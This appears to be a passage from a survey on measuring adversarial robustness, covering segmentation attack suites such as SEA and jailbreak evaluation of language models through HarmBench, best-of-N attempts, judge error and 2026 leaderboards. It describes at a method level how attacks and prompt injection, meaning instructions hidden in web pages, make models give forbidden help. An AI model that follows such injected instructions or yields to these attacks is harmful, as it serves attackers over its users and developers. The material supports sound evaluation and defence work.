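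AutoAttack is also the stronger test of a claim about one particular ℓ∞ budget, and its results can be compared with years of earlier ones. Proofs of robustness usually apply to one budget too, so an attack score at the same budget is needed to measure the gap between the proven lower bound on robust accuracy and the upper bound found by attack.

Curves are most useful when people disagree about the budget. Lorenz and colleagues consider 8/255 unrealistically strong. A reader who agrees with them can find the accuracy at 2/255 on a curve but can't work it out from a leaderboard score. For most papers, it makes sense to plot the curve up to the largest change that leaves the labels intact and to report the AutoAttack score at the standard budget beside it.

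## Does the method carry over to segmentation and language models?

An image classifier gives one answer per image, which anyone can check. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so an attack may succeed on only part of an image. A language model writes text, so someone has to decide whether a response counts as a failure. Researchers have built attack suites for both segmentation and language models, but only the segmentation suites keep a fixed perturbation budget.

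### Measuring an attack that partly succeeds

Semantic segmentation divides an image into regions such as road, bird and background. The simplest score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the correct label. Researchers also use intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well the predicted region for a class overlaps the true one:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN the number of the class's pixels it misses.

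Mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over the classes in one of two ways. Class-wise mIoU adds up the pixels from all the test images and then computes one IoU per class. Image-wise mIoU computes the IoUs within each image and averages the results over images, so a small object can count as much as a large one.

Suppose a test set has two images of 1,000 pixels each, one with a bird that covers 400 pixels and the other with a bird that covers 10. An attack makes the model label the small bird as background and changes nothing else. Pixel accuracy is still 99.5%. Class-wise mIoU is 98.5%, because the model correctly labels 400 of the 410 bird pixels. Image-wise mIoU is only 74.8%, because the IoU for "bird" in the second image is zero.

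### A suite for segmentation

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) explain why cross-entropy works badly for attacking segmentation models. Its gradient is largest for pixels that the model already gets wrong. This does no harm in classification, where the attack is finished once the model's answer is wrong. In a segmentation image with 100,000 pixels, however, the attack keeps working on pixels it has already flipped and does little to change the rest.

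Their suite, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), runs Auto-PGD for 300 iterations with each of three losses:

- The Jensen-Shannon loss has a gradient that fades as a pixel becomes confidently wrong.
- Masked cross-entropy ignores pixels that are already wrong.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

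The balanced loss targets mIoU. A class's IoU can't exceed the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly, TP / (TP + FN), so lowering that share for every class lowers the maximum possible mIoU. Each run starts with twice the allowed budget and reduces it in two stages, which worked better than restarts or more iterations at the final budget.

For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging attack on each image. Class-wise mIoU is harder to minimise because every image contributes to the same totals, and three attacks on 1,000 images give 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. SEA starts with the single attack that works best overall, then goes through the images in random order and switches attacks wherever that lowers mIoU. It stops when no switch helps, usually after 5 to 10 rounds. This may miss the best combination, but the result is still a valid upper bound on the worst-case mIoU because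 it comes from real attacked images.

These are results at 8/255 for an adversarially trained model on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs:

| Attack | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 75.9% |
| CosPGD (earlier attack) | 77.8% | 47.3% |
| SegPGD (earlier attack) | 74.2% | 41.4% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 73.9% | 41.3% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 74.0% | 40.6% |
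| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 77.4% | 38.4% |
| All of SEA | 71.7% | 34.6% |

The balanced attack is the strongest single attack by mIoU, though it is one of the weakest by pixel accuracy. Combining the attacks lowered mIoU by another 3.8 points, far more than AutoAttack usually gains over its best individual attack on a classifier.

SEA has no black-box attack. Croce, Singh and Hein warn that it may therefore overstate the robustness of models that mask their gradients.

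### Models that protect large objects and lose small ones

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity tested 22 adversarially trained models with ten attacks, including SEA's, at a budget of 8/255. They kept the most damaging attack on each image.

The models trained on an equal mix of attacked and ordinary images had almost no robustness. None kept more than 0.51% pixel accuracy under attack, although earlier papers had presented this kind of training as a defence. Models trained only on attacked images did better, but their ranking depended on the measure. The table compares two of them on Pascal VOC, one from Croce, Singh and Hein and one that Halmosi and colleagues trained using SegPGD.

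| Measure | Croce, Singh and Hein: no attack | Under attack | SegPGD training: no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 93.10% | 70.57% | 79.12% | 46.15% |
| Class-wise mIoU | 73.53% | 32.66% | 23.27% | 5.88% |
| Image-wise mIoU | 75.11% | 12.89% | 36.10% | 13.31% |

Croce, Singh and Hein's model looks more than five times as robust as the other model by class-wise mIoU, but only about equally robust by image-wise mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that Croce, Singh and Hein's model learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones, and the predicted labels support this. In one example, the attack erased small birds completely but left much of a large bird.

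Pixel accuracy also hides failures because 74% of the pixels in the test images are background. Excluding them lowers the accuracy of Croce, Singh and Hein's model under attack from 70.57% to 55.50%.

Image-wise mIoU also has a weakness, because assigning even one pixel to a class that isn't in the image gives that class an IoU of zero. Some of the drop may therefore come from small patches of wrong labels rather than lost objects. An evaluator who cares about small objects could also report results by object size.

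No attack was best on every model. On one model for Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, a cross-entropy attack with a different optimiser did the most damage on 66.6% of images. On Croce, Singh and Hein's model, the same attack was best on only 7.6% of images, and the Jensen-Shannon attack on 42.2%. So cross-entropy can still be useful in a suite, even though it is a poor choice as the only loss.

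### Segmentation work since 2024

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares 76 segmentation models by their lowest mIoU under three attacks of 20 iterations each. Almost all the models failed completely at a budget of 8/255, which was too large to rank them. The benchmark also reports a strong correlation between mIoU and pixel accuracy. This seems to conflict with Halmosi and colleagues' results, but the benchmark uses class-wise mIoU, and models that fail completely score near zero on both measures, which makes the measures agree.

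*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a loss with an adjustable setting, q. The loss multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Setting q = 1 gives ordinary cross-entropy, and lower values concentrate the attack on pixels that the model still classifies correctly with confidence.

No single value of q was best for every model, dataset and budget, and combining several values beat the best single one in every test. On a Pascal VOC model at a budget of 12/255, pixel accuracy was 52.4% under attack with cross-entropy, 31.5% with the best single value of q, and 27.2% with the combination.

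The final attack moves q from −2 to 1 during one run. It was best or tied for best among six attacks in 16 of 21 tests by pixel accuracy and 13 of 21 by mIoU. However, the comparison left out SEA's balanced attack, the one designed for mIoU. On what appears to be the same Pascal VOC model at 8/255, the new attack reduced mIoU to 39.0%, compared with 38.4% for the balanced attack and 34.6% for all of SEA. The new loss would be a useful addition to SEA but doesn't replace it.

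*SegPAR* (2026) describes a black-box attack, a type that SEA lacks. The attack uses only the predicted labels and changes at most about 5% of the pixels. On Pascal VOC, it needed an average of 680 queries against one widely used model. It limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change, so its scores can't be added directly to an ℓ∞ suite.

### What changes with language models

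Researchers who attack language models usually test whether the model will help with something its developer has forbidden. This differs from attacking a classifier in several ways.

Text is discrete, so it has no equivalent of brightening a pixel by 1/255, and replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The attacker also doesn't need to keep the original wording, because only the response matters. Evaluators therefore have no agreed ε, so they limit the attacker's number of attempts, computation or money instead.

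"Targeted" and "untargeted" also need new definitions. A targeted attack may aim for one fixed string or for one specified harmful behaviour, which many responses could satisfy. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's output violates any of the developer's rules. As with classifiers, the broader, untargeted definition can only make success more likely.

Finally, checking success requires a judge, which may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for one behaviour y, one attack method g and one model f:

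ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σᵢ c( f(xᵢ), y )

Here x₁ to x_N are the prompts the method produces, and c is the judge, which returns 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The measure is targeted because a harmful response about something else doesn't count.

### How HarmBench combines methods

HarmBench was an early attempt to standardise these tests. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test procedures in earlier papers. Some success rates changed by up to 30% depending on how much text the model was allowed to write, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

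The benchmark contains 510 harmful behaviours, with 100 for developing attacks and defences and 410 for the final test. Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model to judge the responses for most of them. It counts a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success even if the result wouldn't work, so that a model doesn't look safe just because it is incompetent.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods and 33 models. Every method and every model did badly in at least one pairing. They ranked both by average success rate, which doesn't show how many behaviours an attacker could obtain by trying all the methods.

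Suppose three methods each succeed on 20 of 100 requests. An attacker who tries all three succeeds on 20 requests if the methods succeed on the same ones, and on 60 if their successes don't overlap. If their successes are statistically independent, the expected share is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. The methods' average success rate is 20% in all three cases.

| Overlap between the methods | Average ASR | ASR of the whole suite |
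|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20% | 20% |
| Independent | 20% | 48.8% |
| None | 20% | 60% |

In general, the suite's success rate lies between the highest rate of any single method and the sum of all the methods' rates, capped at 100%. As with image classifiers, computing the exact rate requires each method's result on each request.

HarmBench also shows why testing with one attack isn't enough. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against a single attack method, which then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. But averaged over all the methods, the trained model was less robust than both of the smaller Llama 2 models. The training helped less against methods unlike the one it used.

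### Which requests count as harmful

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when success rates can support a comparison between models or attacks. One problem is the choice of requests. In a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, the requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time without any attack, depending on the model. In some categories the rate was between 80% and 94%.

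Many of the requests were harmless, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly wouldn't in two, and was borderline in seven. The test counts answering such questions as a failure, even though the model may be behaving exactly as its developer intended.

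Removing these requests would lower the success rate without any change to the model. An average over behaviours therefore depends on which behaviours are listed, much as an average over target classes depends on which classes are included.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed later. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

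1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each response independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k = 392 responses succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate had 392 responses per request to choose from and the other had one, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is better.

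They also tested repetition without any attack by collecting 50 responses from a Llama 2 model to each of the 160 unaltered requests. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 attack methods, which also allowed about 50 attempts, had reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two tests used different judges, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. But a new method's success rate is evidence that the method works only if it is clearly higher than the rate from plain repetition.

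The success rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate over many attempts. If each of 100 requests has a 10% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who tries each one 50 times will succeed on nearly all of them. If 10 requests always succeed and 90 never do, the rate stays at 10% however often the attacker tries.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. For large N, the share of requests that withstand N attempts is then approximately

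Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) · N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function. The parameter a is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. With a = 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the number of surviving requests. With a = 0.25, it takes sixteen times as many. An evaluator could estimate the curve from a moderate number of attempts, but the prediction depends on the requests with the lowest probabilities, which are the hardest to measure.

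### When the judge is wrong

If a is now the true success rate, the rate an evaluator should expect to measure is

measured ASR = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a)

TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They differ because the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. A fair comparison therefore requires the judge to make the same kinds of error on both models, not just to be equally accurate.

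Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench. A dedicated classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general-purpose language models flagged only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses, although 81% to 94% of the responses they flagged were harmful. For every 100 harmful responses, the classifier would report about 117 successful attacks, and the least sensitive language model would report about 7.

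In a harder test, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used five attack methods on four models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%, although the text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. Four other judges then classified a balanced sample of these responses, and their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

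This means that a judge's flags can be mostly wrong when an attack has produced thousands of responses and the evaluator keeps only those that look harmful. It doesn't mean that judges are no better than chance in ordinary use, because the sample left out every response that the original judge had labelled safe, including plain refusals, which are the easiest to recognise.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge's error will be counted as a successful attack. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If the errors are independent, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the method that relied most on repetition had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

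With image classifiers, adding another attack to the suite can only bring the estimate closer to the true robust accuracy, because running the model confirms each error. When an unreliable judge scores the responses, another attack can also add false successes, so the suite's measured success rate may be higher than the true one. The judge can also miss real successes, which lowers the measured rate. The measured rate is therefore not a bound in either direction unless someone checks the responses.

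Using several judges doesn't solve this. On some behaviours in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Collecting several flagged responses for each request helps more. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, ten flags give a 92% chance that at least one is correct. But a judge may misread every response to the same request in the same way, so having people check a sample is safer.

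### Benchmarks and developers' reports in 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, measures the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt. It covers 54 models and tests them with requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, Gray Swan reported rates of 5.7% on the chemical test and 6.2% on the biological test for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% on the chemical test for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

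These rates allow a comparison at one attempt, but they don't show what a persistent attacker could do. If every request had the same chance of success, 50 independent attempts would raise the 5.7% rate to 95% and the 1.4% rate to 51%. If instead a few requests always succeeded and the rest almost never did, more attempts would change almost nothing.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed against attacks costing less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

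Measuring the cost of a successful attack resembles running a minimum-norm attack, with money in place of distance, so the reported cost is an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest successful attack. It also includes repeated attempts, because an attacker has to pay for each one.

Developers publish their own figures, often as the share of attacks that failed. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make a model follow unauthorised instructions. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, where the instructions are hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. About 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about 287 in 10,000 indirect attacks. A combined average would hide this difference and would vary with the proportion of each kind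 of attack in the test.

High scores can also mean that the attacks have become too easy to resist. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, so the company trained a model to search for new weaknesses. Such a model can keep a test difficult as defences improve, but scores from successive versions of the attacker aren't comparable unless OpenAI also runs each new version on the older models.
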